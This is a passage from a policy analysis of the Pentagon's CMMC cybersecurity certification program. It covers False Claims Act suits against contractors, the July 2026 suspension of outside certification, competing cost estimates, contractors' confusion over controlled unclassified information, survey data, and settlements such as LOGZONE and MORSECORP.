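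The department also maintains that a company can be liable even if nobody broke into its network. This matters for deterrence, because otherwise a company could post a false score and bet that no intruder would come.

In March 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, chaired by the Vice President, to coordinate the government's work against fraud in federal programs. The order tells the Attorney General to promote whistleblower suits, but only over fraud in federal benefit programs, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. That instruction doesn't cover defense contracts, but Sidley Austin describes the June 2026 LOGZONE settlement as part of the task force's work. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) instead calls it the latest action under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative.

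The initiative seems to have continued under its own name, since Jenner & Block reported in July that the Justice Department was still devoting resources to it. But it may move out of the Civil Division. The department created a National Fraud Enforcement Division in April, and at mid-year lawyers were still waiting to learn whether False Claims Act cases would move there, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

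### The argument from cost

When every company must be inspected, careful companies pay for inspections as well as careless ones. With fraud suits and spot checks, an honest company pays for its security and its self-assessment, and the heavy costs fall on companies that lied.

The Pentagon's 2020 figures suggest that spot checks would cost companies far less than routine inspections of every contractor. Inspecting each of the roughly 39,000 companies that win contracts with the 7012 clause once every three years would require about 13,000 government inspections a year. At $50,676 each, the department's estimate for a high assessment of a small company, the companies would pay about $660 million a year. At the same rate, the 110 high assessments that the department planned each year would cost them less than $6 million. The comparison is rough because many of those companies hold no CUI and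 larger companies' costs differ, but sampling would still be far cheaper after any reasonable correction.

Spot checks can deter even companies that are never checked. Lying becomes unprofitable when the chance of exposure times its cost exceeds what the company saves by neglecting its network. Whistleblowers raise that chance without new inspectors. A network administrator sees the real network every week, while an outside assessor would visit once every three years and see mostly what the company presented. The company cannot know whether that administrator has already filed a sealed complaint, and the False Claims Act allows at least six years to sue. Liability also covers every invoice during the contract, including those sent long after an assessor has left.

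The Pentagon's current spot checks are weaker than this argument requires. Because DIBCAC favors companies on important programs, a small subcontractor can reasonably expect never to see an assessor. A company that is chosen gets months of notice, in which it can fix a lot, although it can't change the score it posted two years earlier. Selecting some companies at random and at short notice would better deter small suppliers from posting false scores. It would also let the department estimate how many posted scores are false, a figure it has never published.

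Even well-designed checks would leave gaps. A large fine does little to deter a small company that a much smaller fine would already bankrupt, and fraud law cannot deter a company that sincerely believes its score is right. Suits also come years after the false statement, and a settlement cannot undo the theft of a drawing. Much of the commentary on the danger of these suits comes from law firms that sell compliance advice to contractors, so it may overstate the risk.

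### The challenge to whistleblower suits

Defendants have also argued that whistleblower suits are unconstitutional. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies for allegedly inflating Medicare bills. The defendants argued that a private person who sues in the government's name exercises power that the Constitution reserves for the President and properly appointed officers. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024 and dismissed the case. The ruling was the only one to strike down the whistleblower provisions, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

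On September 1, 2026, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama overturned that decision. Judge Branch reasoned that an officer of the United States must hold a continuing position, and that a whistleblower does not because the role lasts for one case, brings at most a one-time payment, and cannot pass to someone else. The court did not decide whether whistleblowers have significant government authority. It also told the trial judge to consider the arguments that the President cannot adequately supervise private suits and that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone.

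According to *Tick Tock* (Sievert, Harris and colleagues, 2026), the defendants had until October 16 to ask for a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court. No report of either filing had appeared by early December.

Similar challenges are pending in two other federal appeals courts. In 2023 Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett saw substantial arguments against whistleblower suits, but in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take up the question. The Justice Department is defending the suits. They look safe for the near future, but a ruling from the Court could still end them.

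The government can also end an individual suit. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's case about Pfizer's vaccine trials. The government had at first declined to join the case and later asked for its dismissal. A whistleblower may bring the suit, but "the claims remain the Government's to control" (Willett 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*). This control helps answer the objection that nobody supervises whistleblowers, but it also means that a whistleblower may be unable to pursue a supplier that the government would prefer to leave alone.

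If the Supreme Court struck down whistleblower suits, the Attorney General could still sue, and government assessments could still lead to settlements like LOGZONE's. But most of the cybersecurity settlements so far began with whistleblowers. Without them, the government would have to find nearly all the false scores itself, with only a few hundred assessments a year.

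## The case that certification costs more than it protects

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, suspended outside certification in July 2026 because they thought it was driving small suppliers out of defense work just as the military needed more of them. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had argued this to the Pentagon for months and supplied the most widely quoted cost figures.

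The strongest version of this argument is that a machine shop paying for an inspection has less to spend on machines, engineers or security itself. If the shop decides that defense work is no longer worth the trouble, the military loses a parts supplier, and losing enough suppliers could also weaken the country.

### What the two memoranda changed

On July 13, Davies issued a policy memorandum and Duffey issued another telling the department's buyers how to carry it out. The procedures attached to Duffey's memorandum, the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026), allow program managers to require a CMMC self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2 but prohibit them from requiring certification by a private assessor or Level 3 certification by DIBCAC, the government's own team. The suspension covers the planned second, third and fourth phases, as SmallGovCon's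 *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026), a post on a law blog for small contractors, notes.

On September 3 John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, turned the suspension into a binding instruction to contracting officers, MeriTalk reported. Some program offices had not waited for November to require outside certification in their purchases, and contracting officers must now remove that requirement. For an open call for bids, they must issue an amendment as soon as practicable. For a signed contract, they must remove it before they next extend the contract or at the next routine modification, so it can stay on paper for months. The department also stopped granting waivers, since no requirement was left to waive.

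The duty to protect CUI did not change. In early December 2026 the position was this:

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| The 7012 clause and the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | In force |
| CMMC self-assessment, with a senior official's yearly affirmation | Program offices may require it |
| Certification by an accredited private assessor (Level 2) | Program offices may not require it |
| Government certification (Level 3) | Program offices may not require it |
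| Government checks of selected companies | Continuing |
| The 2024 program rule and the CMMC contract clause | Unchanged |

Neither official changed a regulation. No Federal Register notice accompanied the memoranda, according to NCMBC, a North Carolina organization that helps companies win military contracts. The department still has the power to ask for outside certification but has stopped using it, so it could probably restart the program with another memorandum. Abolishing or redesigning the program would take a new rule.

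The memoranda also left subcontractors in some doubt. Their agreements are with other companies, not the government, and nobody had explained how to remove certification requirements from them, as Ramish and Prince (2026) noted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*. Small suppliers are the most exposed. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that prime contractors had been demanding Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not involve CUI, in case it someday might. The department had expected most small companies to need only Level 1.

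### The reasons Davies and Duffey gave

Davies wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its supplier base quickly. She blamed high costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timelines for pushing new and small companies out of the market. Duffey said industry could not build quickly enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork", as Lopez (2026) reported for the department in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

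Callye Keen, who runs Kform, a small manufacturer in Virginia, told reporters that every year he had to decide whether to buy equipment, invest in a robot, hire an engineer or pay for compliance. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported his remarks from a tour of the company by Davies, Duffey and the head of the SBA.

The approaching deadline gave the officials a more practical reason to suspend the requirement. In an October 2025 report by CyberSheath, a compliance company, only 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared for an outside assessment, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). If most suppliers had still been unprepared on November 10, program offices would have had to exclude them or waive the requirement on a large scale. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already warned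 that frequent waivers could undermine the program's long-term viability. On this reasoning, openly suspending the requirement was better than keeping it and not applying it.

It is a good argument for delaying certification but a weaker one against certification itself, because the companies weren't ready to be inspected on controls that most of them had promised years earlier to put in place. Dave Schroeder, who directs national security initiatives at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought their lack of readiness was probably the real reason for the suspension.

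There is less evidence for the officials' central claim, that certification was forcing companies out. When the SBA announced its support, it said many firms had left or considered leaving defense work but gave no number. Ramish and Prince note that small companies' participation in the defense industrial base has shrunk significantly over the past 15 years. Most of that period came before the department put CMMC into any contract, so other causes must explain much of the decline.

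### What each cost estimate includes

The SBA (2026) estimated that a small company needing an outside assessment could pay about $593,800 in total for each certification, and that one allowed to assess itself could pay about $388,600. When the Pentagon wrote the program rule, it estimated about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment. The SBA's estimate for companies needing an outside assessment is nearly six times the Pentagon's, and most of the difference probably comes from which costs each agency counted.

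| Estimate for a small company | Amount | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outside assessment | About $102,000 | About $31,000 for the assessor; the rest is preparation, documentation, staff time and the affirmation | Buying and running the security systems |
| SBA, outside assessment | Up to about $593,800 | Total compliance costs, with no breakdown | Not stated |
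| SBA, self-assessment | Up to about $388,600 | Total compliance costs, with no breakdown | Not stated |

Critics can make a serious case using only the Pentagon's figure of $102,000 for a three-year certificate, or $34,000 a year. For the machine shop with a two-year, $2 million Navy contract, that is 3.4 percent of the contract's annual revenue. A smaller shop with $200,000 a year in defense work would pay the same $34,000, which is 17 percent of that revenue and could easily exceed its profit. The assessor's fee is less than a third of the total, so free inspections would still leave most of the cost.

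Certification is also expensive for the industry as a whole. The law firm Pillsbury, citing the program rule, puts the cost at $104,670 to $117,768 per business for about 76,000 businesses. One round of assessments would therefore cost $8 billion to $9 billion, or almost $3 billion a year.

The government would pay part of the cost of certification itself. *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (Federal News Network, 2025) reports that Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official working on the program, said contractors would pass the expense on and weapons programs would cost more. But a company can pass on a cost only once it has a contract. The department declined to promise that it would reimburse reassessments, and according to CSIS, a supplier on a fixed-price contract must guess its compliance costs and include them in its bid. A newcomer must pay for systems, training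 and an assessment before it can compete, while an established supplier may already have a compliant network. For a department that wants new suppliers, this burden on newcomers may be the critics' most convincing complaint, and it doesn't depend on which cost estimate is right.

The SBA's figures, by contrast, partly weaken the case for the suspension they helped to justify. The two cost estimates differ by $205,200, about 35 percent of the larger one, so the suspension saves a small company at most about a third of its bill. If both estimates describe companies that hold CUI, the rest of the cost remains when a company assesses itself, and the department still requires those companies to meet all 110 requirements.

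### Who should count the cost of a 2017 obligation

The Pentagon left the cost of security systems out of its estimate because contractors with CUI have had to meet NIST SP 800-171 since the end of 2017. CSIS considers this reasonable and says some critics confuse the price of an inspection with the much larger price of meeting the standard. To meet the standard, a company may need new login tools, encryption or a separate network for CUI, and then has to pay for licenses, monitoring and staff every year.

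It is fair for the Pentagon not to count security spending that contracts already required as a cost of CMMC. For example, one shop might have spent $200,000 on its network in 2017 because its contract required it, while a neighboring shop signed the same contract, spent nothing and perhaps underbid the first. Counting the second shop's overdue $200,000 as a cost of CMMC would treat its neglect as a reason not to inspect it.

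One good reply from critics is that blame doesn't matter when predicting how many suppliers will leave. A shop owner decides whether to stay based on what the shop must spend now. If the shop would have spent nothing without an inspection, the inspection caused the spending, whatever the owner promised in 2017.

The other reply is that CMMC changed the legal requirement. Previously, a company could comply with a plan of action that had no enforceable deadline, but CMMC limits those plans to 180 days. Ramish and Prince treat full implementation as a requirement of the program separate from outside verification. A company that had followed the old rules in good faith could therefore face real new costs, which the Pentagon's estimate left out.

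The July suspension did not reduce those costs, however. It removed the outside inspection but kept the stricter standard for companies that assess themselves at Level 2. A company that does all the security work saves only the assessor's fee and some of the cost of preparation. To save the much larger cost of the security work, it would have to skip that work and then either give up the contracts or post a false score. The critics' argument about small suppliers therefore better supports cheaper or narrower security requirements, or public money to pay for them, than removing outside inspection.

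Congress has been considering a $50 million grant program in the 2027 defense bill to help small and nontraditional contractors with CMMC costs. The money would pay for about 490 outside assessments at the Pentagon's estimate, or about 84 companies' full costs at the SBA's. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans that companies would repay through their contract rates. It says that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already run grant programs that cover CMMC costs.

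### The reply from the assessors' side

The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors, answered the department on August 14. In *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), it argued that the Pentagon can verify contractors only through their own statements, government inspectors or private inspectors. It said that relying on contractors' statements had failed even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent, and that the government could not build a large enough inspection force of its own.

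The Cyber AB agreed with CSIS that meeting the 110 requirements is by far the largest cost. It saw only two ways to cut that cost substantially. The government could pay part of it through grants or tax credits, or small companies could work inside a secure network run by the government or a prime contractor. Companies using such a network would have much less to protect because they wouldn't store drawings on their own computers.

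The Cyber AB also suggested ways to reduce the cost of the inspection itself. The department could require two certified assessors on each team instead of three, replace the months-long government background investigation of assessors with a commercial one, and give companies credit for security certificates they already hold. The Cyber AB admitted that none of these changes would reduce costs drastically.

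The organization's most useful evidence comes from its own experience, since its contract with the Pentagon holds it to the same standard. It said its self-assessments had "lacked the necessary rigor" compared with the practice assessment it later paid for and with DIBCAC's inspection. It blamed a conflict of interest, because technical staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. This experience supports outside inspection, especially since the organization had strong reasons to assess itself carefully.

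The same account also supports the critics, because it shows that part of what companies spend on certification goes on proof that doesn't improve security. The Cyber AB described writing policies and running exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations", and said that most of the standard's documentation adds work without a matching reduction in risk. If the body that runs the inspections found this, a twenty-person machine shop probably would too.

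The Cyber AB's case that small companies can afford certification is less persuasive. About 80 percent of the assessment firms are small businesses, and they had to pass a government inspection against the same 110 requirements without being able to charge the cost to a defense contract. But these are computer security companies, so meeting the standard is close to their ordinary work, and a certificate lets them sell assessments. Their success is weak evidence that a shop that makes turbine blades can afford certification.

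The Cyber AB counted about 2,000 contractors that had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025. That is less than 3 percent of the 76,000 businesses the Pentagon expected to need one, and the best-prepared companies probably came first. These contractors paid for a certificate that no program office may now require, and competitors can bid for the same work with a self-assessment. The Cyber AB asked the department to preserve a meaningful status for existing certificates under any new system and to let assessments continue while officials write new rules. It warned that the assessment industry would not survive another long pause.

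Assessors earn fees from certification, so everyone on this side of the debate has money at stake. That is a reason to discount the Cyber AB's claim that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. Its admissions about its own paperwork and self-assessments deserve more weight because they run against its interest.

*CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) also opposed loosening the standard. Arrington previously held Davies's job as Pentagon chief information officer. Byte Back (2026), the law firm Husch Blackwell's blog, noted that the suspension was awkwardly timed, because American agencies and 15 international partners warned the same day that Russian attackers were targeting poorly configured routers in the defense industry and other sectors.

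### The reform review

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the program. It includes acquisition, intelligence, legal and public affairs officials, along with the SBA and the White House, but she would not name the members. She told it to recommend a framework that replaces "prohibitive, third-party compliance models" with realistic security measures. She thus described the present system as a failure before the review began, although she also told reporters that the outcome could range from small adjustments to an overhaul.

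The department asked industry seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) lists. It asked companies to name their five most prohibitive costs, the controls that reduced risk the most, and the controls that added the most expense for the least benefit. The answers could help shorten the standard, which accounts for most of the cost.

On September 9 Davies said the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that more than half supported the pause and some level of reform. This supports the critics only modestly, because respondents chose to reply to a request about burdens, and a company could want simpler paperwork and still want inspections. Universities, for example, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance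 experts, according to Cummings (2026) in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*.

Davies also complained that an assessment shows a company's security only on the day of the inspection, while attacks change constantly. She is right, but a self-assessment has the same limit and is done by a less neutral assessor. The Cyber AB accepted part of the criticism. A certified company that significantly changes its network must pay for a complete new assessment, which discourages improvements. The Cyber AB proposed assessing only the changes and easing the burden on companies that monitor their networks continuously.

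Her other complaint was that CMMC protects information but does nothing to keep a production line running during an attack. An attacker who shuts down the only factory making a missile part could do serious harm without copying any files. Contractors also said that government offices mark CUI inconsistently, which leaves them unsure what they have to protect.

In late October, Federal News Network obtained the department's internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of the reporting from the security company Hive Systems, lists software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needs protection as the costs respondents raised most often. Some also complained about assessors' fees. Most of these costs come from the standard or from the government's marking of documents, and they remain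 during the suspension.

By then the task force had outlined several options. In the shorter term, the department could give assessors more consistent guidance, mark CUI better, and explain more clearly which of a company's systems the rules cover. Slower changes include accepting work done under other security frameworks, changing the deadlines for closing certain gaps, and moving to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form, so outside certification could return for some contracts. The department had approved none of these steps.

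Davies had promised to publish the task force's report, and her original schedule implied a late September release. In September she gave no new date but ruled out a study lasting six to twelve months, according to Secureframe (2026), a company that sells compliance software. The suspension was still in place on November 10, and no final report had appeared by early December.

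## Why contractors fell short of rules they had accepted

A company that accepted the 7012 clause and failed to secure its network may have lied, misunderstood the clause, or lacked the money or skill to follow it. The right remedy depends on the cause. Fraud suits deter companies that know their statements are false, but they do little about an owner who misread the standard in good faith. That owner needs clearer rules or an outsider to point out the mistake. A company that understands the rules but can't pay to meet them needs money, narrower requirements, or access to someone else's secure network. An inspector could find the security gaps at any of these companies but wouldn't fund the repairs.

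### Why a careful company can lose the bid

A contractor pays the full cost of protecting a technical drawing, but the military bears most of the loss if someone steals it. The military also can't see how well each bidder protects its network. Every bidder therefore has a reason to spend too little on security.

Suppose two machine shops bid for a one-year Navy contract to make turbine blades. All the numbers in this example are invented.

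| | Careful shop | Careless shop |
|---|---|---|
| Making the blades | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Meeting the 110 requirements | $60,000 | $0 |
| Profit | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Bid | $1,000,000 | $940,000 |
| Promise to the Navy | Will meet all 110 requirements | Will meet all 110 requirements |

If the Navy chooses by price, the careless shop wins. The careful shop could match the lower bid only by losing $20,000.

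Suppose good security cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, and a theft would cost the military $10 million and the shop $200,000. Security then saves the military an average of $400,000 a year and the shop $8,000. The country gains far more than the $60,000 that security costs, but the shop would spend $60,000 to save itself $8,000.

Neglecting security thus leaves the shop $52,000 a year better off. If a fraud settlement would cost it $600,000, lying is profitable unless each year of it carries at least about a 9 percent chance of exposure. The Pentagon's planned inspections would have reached fewer than 1 percent of contractors a year, so nearly all of that risk would have to come from whistleblowers. If the Navy paid the $60,000 separately, the careful shop could compete, but the careless one could take the payment and still spend nothing on security unless someone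 checked.

The careless owner may honestly believe that passwords and antivirus software satisfy the standard, and would then submit the same bid as a liar. When a buyer can compare prices but not security, contracts tend to go to whoever most underestimates the cost of complying, so poor security can spread through an industry in which few people lie.

The example fits fixed-price competitions best, since a company that is the only maker of a part can raise its price to cover security. Still, contractors' survey answers are consistent with the example. CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026) found that 90 percent of 302 contractors surveyed wanted the government to set minimum cybersecurity standards for every federal contractor. A careful bidder would want that, because its rivals would then face the same costs. The respondents'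 most common fear about non-compliance was losing contracts.

### Confusion about what to protect

A contractor can't protect CUI reliably if it doesn't know which documents contain it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) found that Pentagon staff applied the required markings inconsistently, and that the department didn't require its offices to check a sample of documents for errors. Much of the confusion therefore began inside the government, since contractors generally applied the markings correctly.

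The department has since measured part of the problem. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), the department's offices reviewed more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024. They reported that the block showing who controls the information was missing from 9 percent of the 2023 documents and incomplete in another 4 percent. In the 2024 documents, it was missing from 11 percent and incomplete in another 7 percent. These figures come from the offices' own reviews, and they exclude the mistakes that trouble contractors most, which are sensitive files that arrive with no marking and public information that arrives marked as CUI.

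Contractors described both mistakes in comments that the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association that supported the July suspension, sent to the Pentagon in August 2026. One company had received purchasing documents marked CUI that seemed to contain only publicly available company information. It warned that contractors may also receive files that aren't clearly identifiable as CUI until someone opens them. The accounts are anonymous responses to a request for complaints, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

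Late or missing warnings cause particular trouble for a company that keeps CUI on a small separate network, called an enclave. An enclave saves money because the 110 requirements apply to a few computers instead of the whole business. Government purchasing systems generally list one contact for each company and have no dependable way to record where CUI should go. If an official emails a drawing that contains CUI to the ordinary sales address, it ends up on the wrong network.

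Companies also struggle to decide where the protected network ends. Another of the coalition's respondents warned that a poorly drawn boundary can bring personnel and accounting systems under the requirements and greatly increase costs. A boundary that is too narrow leaves CUI outside it. Two honest managers could also draw different boundaries around the same building and so calculate different scores.

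Defense officials who handle these contracts often understand the rules little better than the contractors do. GAO reported that by September 2025 only 267 members of the Pentagon's acquisition workforce had completed its introductory CMMC course, which opened that February. The program office had hoped that about 113,000 would take it within a year of the program's start. Cummings reported complaints from universities that officials put CUI requirements into contracts that involve no CUI. According to Harper, the Pentagon chief information officer's staff have acknowledged the criticism that "inconsistent" marking creates "operational friction".

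The standard's wording also makes compliance harder. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for technology in higher education, told the Pentagon that many requirements are so open to different interpretations that they frustrate institutions trying to comply. It also asked for legal protection for organizations that follow published guidance and document their efforts. The False Claims Act already does not penalize honest mistakes, but a university may have to go through an investigation to show that its mistake was honest.

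*Reality Check* (Engel, 2019) reports on about 50 defense contractors that the security company Sera-Brynn assessed between December 2017 and February 2019. Many thought that a requirement to control "mobile code", meaning software that a web page or document can load and run, was about mobile phones. Many also misread a rule on "local" access and used multifactor authentication only for remote users. But Engel attributed the 91 percent failure to fully meet the multifactor requirement mainly to cost, complexity and inconvenience, so misreading was only one of several causes.

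Some contractors hadn't read the rules. Engel cited a National Defense Industrial Association survey in which fewer than 60 percent of respondents had read the cybersecurity clause and about 45 percent had not read NIST SP 800-171. An owner who promises to follow a document without reading it may be reckless under the False Claims Act.

Confusion also doesn't explain the most obvious gaps. Some of Sera-Brynn's clients still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Technical staff usually welcomed the assessors' findings because they confirmed what the staff already suspected. Engel blamed the unfixed problems on a lack of money and people. So in many companies someone probably knew about the weaknesses, even if the person who signed the contract did not.

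### Money, skill and help

Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense industrial base, according to GAO. The 7012 clause requires prime contractors to pass it down to subcontractors with CUI, but does not require them to explain the requirements or help pay for them.

The Pentagon offers free help, but few companies use it. By July 2025, GAO counted 21,535 companies in Project Spectrum, a program of cybersecurity advice and training, or about 11 percent of the roughly 200,000 companies in the industrial base. The National Security Agency's services for contractors had about 1,600 participants, and a trial of a secure cloud network for small companies had 75. These figures understate how much of the need the programs meet, because many suppliers hold no CUI and need little help. Even so, 75 companies is very few for the kind of service that could spare a small company most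 of the work.

One small company told the coalition that maintaining compliance could take up much of a full-time job, or more, on top of any consultant's fees. It added that consultants and assessors can disagree about the same network, so a company may have to pay for advice twice. A small manufacturer had hired a consultant because it had no compliance staff. Another respondent warned that a company doing the work alone might fail its self-attestation "due to lack of expertise".

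Some contractors can't comply even with more funding. A health care company said that medical device manufacturers generally don't support the encryption the standard requires, and that altering a device could void its warranty or regulatory approval. Some devices have no compliant alternative. That company needs an exception or a different requirement.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether contractors fell short for lack of money. CyberSheath's 302 respondents reported spending an average of $155,204 a year on compliance; 53 percent called their budget about right and 24 percent called it more than enough. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, inferred that money did not seem to be the main bottleneck. But a company that has misread the standard may consider a small budget generous. Only 63 percent of respondents had adopted multifactor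 authentication, which a company with CUI needs to pass a Level 2 assessment. An average can also hide very small companies that spend almost nothing.

### Whether large companies and universities did better

Sera-Brynn's assessments show that large companies did better than small ones but still fell well short of compliance, so a lack of money and skill is probably not the whole explanation.

| Organizations | Result in Sera-Brynn's assessments |
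|---|---|
| All, about 50 | Implemented 39% of the requirements on average; none implemented all of them |
| Large companies | Implemented nearly 60% |
| Small and mid-sized companies | Implemented 34% |
| Companies with annual revenue of $5 million or less | Worst group; the weakest had failed to implement just over 95% |
| Universities | The most secure group |

The three averages are consistent only if about ten of the 50 were large, so the figure for large companies is based on very few cases. Engel thought the results were probably optimistic, because these organizations had sought help. Sera-Brynn also sold assessments, so it had a reason to stress how badly companies needed them.

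Companies with $10 million in revenue complied about as well as companies with $100 million, and the advantage of size was clearest above $500 million. This may be because larger companies also have bigger networks to secure, or because compliance requires dedicated security staff and only the largest companies have enough of them. In either case, a modest grant would probably not bring a mid-sized supplier up to the standard.

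There is no better public comparison for the biggest defense companies, since the 2024 program rule gives no scores from DIBCAC's assessments.

Engel credited the universities' results to their existing practice of keeping research for government clients apart from the rest of their networks, which made the protected area smaller, as an enclave does. But the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) later examined academic and research contractors and found that five did not use automated controls to restrict removable media, four left inactive accounts open, and two did not encrypt workstation hard drives. It blamed contracting officers for not verifying compliance. Even organizations with more money and expertise than a machine shop left basic gaps when nobody checked.

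### What contractors think of their own scores

Companies that sell compliance services paid for the recent surveys of contractors. CyberSheath helps contractors meet the Pentagon's requirements, and Redspin (2026) calls itself the leader in CMMC services. Both gain customers if contractors believe they are unprepared or that certification is worthwhile, so the contractors' answers deserve more weight than the sponsors' commentary.

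CyberSheath has asked similar questions in its survey for several years. Merrill Research conducted the latest survey in May 2026, two months before the suspension. The figures below come from MeriTalk's *Study*.

| Year | Average self-assessed score (out of 110) | Very or extremely confident in the score | Found the rules very hard to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | -25 | Not given | Not given |
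| 2023 | -15 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | -12 | 94% | 54% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% | 52% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% | 40% |

Scores have reached a record high while confidence in them has dropped sharply. The 2026 figures cover only the 67 percent of respondents, about 200 companies, that had submitted a score. In 2025, 42 percent had submitted one, according to CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025). Companies scoring themselves for the first time may be less sure of the result. But if 89 percent of the companies that already had scores were still confident, only about a quarter of the newcomers could have been, so newcomers probably explain only part of the drop.

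A better explanation may be that companies now understand the rules well enough to doubt their answers. The share who found the rules very hard to understand fell by 14 points in two years. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has also been able to require a senior official to affirm a CMMC self-assessment, which gives executives a reason to ask how their staff calculated the score. CyberSheath's researchers said contractors struggled with "producing the evidence necessary to support executive attestation", according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

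Respondents rated themselves 70 percent prepared for certification on average, and only 1 percent felt completely prepared. The average score of 51 is also well below the 88 points CMMC requires. Of those that had already undergone an outside assessment, 63 percent said they passed on the first attempt.

Two other surveys add less evidence. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a Kiteworks survey released the same week was consistent with CyberSheath's. Kiteworks sells secure file-sharing software, including to defense contractors. Redspin's survey, taken in summer 2026, found that 78.2 percent of respondents were still working toward certification or already had it, and 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed their efforts. MeriTalk's article on the survey, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, gives no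 sample size, but the percentages fit about 64 respondents (14 of 64 is 21.9 percent). Three-quarters of the subcontractors, apparently 36 of 47, had heard nothing from their prime contractors about the suspension.

These surveys cannot show how many contractors lied, because a company that knowingly posted a false 110 could also tell a pollster that it was very confident. But respondents in 2024 reported an average score of -12, and nearly all of them trusted their scores. Companies trying to deceive the Pentagon would have reported higher scores, so it is hard to believe that most contractors lied. The typical contractor seems to have made an honest mistake, which outside checks, clearer marking and practical help would address better than lawsuits. Fraud suits still matter for the minority who knew their scores were false, since those scores let them underbid companies that paid for security.

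## What the False Claims Act cases reveal

Between July 2022 and November 2026, at least eleven defense suppliers paid to settle claims that they had misled the government about their cybersecurity. The settlement papers give dates, scores and sums, so they come closer to identifying contractors who knew their statements were false, which surveys cannot do. No court found any of the eleven liable. MORSECORP, a software company, accepted responsibility for the facts in its case. The others did not, so the accounts of what they did are allegations by the government or a whistleblower.

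### Scores that did not match the networks

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, manages property for the Navy's oceanographic command in Mississippi. On October 13, 2021, it posted a perfect score of 110. DIBCAC, the government's own team of assessors, completed its assessment on February 2, 2024 and gave the company a score of -170, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE. Between those dates, the Navy awarded the company a second contract.

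A contractor can lose at most 313 points, and LOGZONE had lost 280. The 33 points it kept could represent anywhere from seven to 33 requirements, plus the security plan, which carries no points. LOGZONE therefore met at most 34 of the 110 requirements it had claimed to meet.

DIBCAC did a medium assessment, which relies mainly on documents and questions. If LOGZONE described some working controls badly, it would have lost points for them. Bad paperwork may explain part of the 280-point gap, but probably not most of it.

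The Navy kept paying LOGZONE after DIBCAC's result, and the invoices in the case run until March 8, 2025, thirteen months later. Under the Supreme Court's *Escobar* ruling, LOGZONE could have cited those payments as evidence that the gaps were immaterial, but the settlement did not resolve that question.

MORSECORP, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, raised violations with several senior executives, including the chief executive, according to his lawsuit as described in Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE*. The company eventually hired an outside consultant. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with MORSECORP gives the dates:

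| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21, 2021 | MORSECORP posts a score of 104 |
| May 2, 2022 | It hires the consultant |
| July 27, 2022 | The consultant reports a score of -142, with about 22% of the requirements implemented |
| January 19, 2023 | Berich sues |
| March 9, 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 15, 2023 | MORSECORP replaces the 104 with a new score of 57 |
| October 2023 | It posts 82 |
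| May 2024 | It posts 110 |

The reported score of 104 might have been a careless mistake. The delay after the consultant's report is much harder to excuse, because the company had the right score and left the wrong one in the Pentagon's database for nearly eleven months, until after the subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts, and also that for more than four years it had used an outside email host without making sure the host met the government's cloud security standard.

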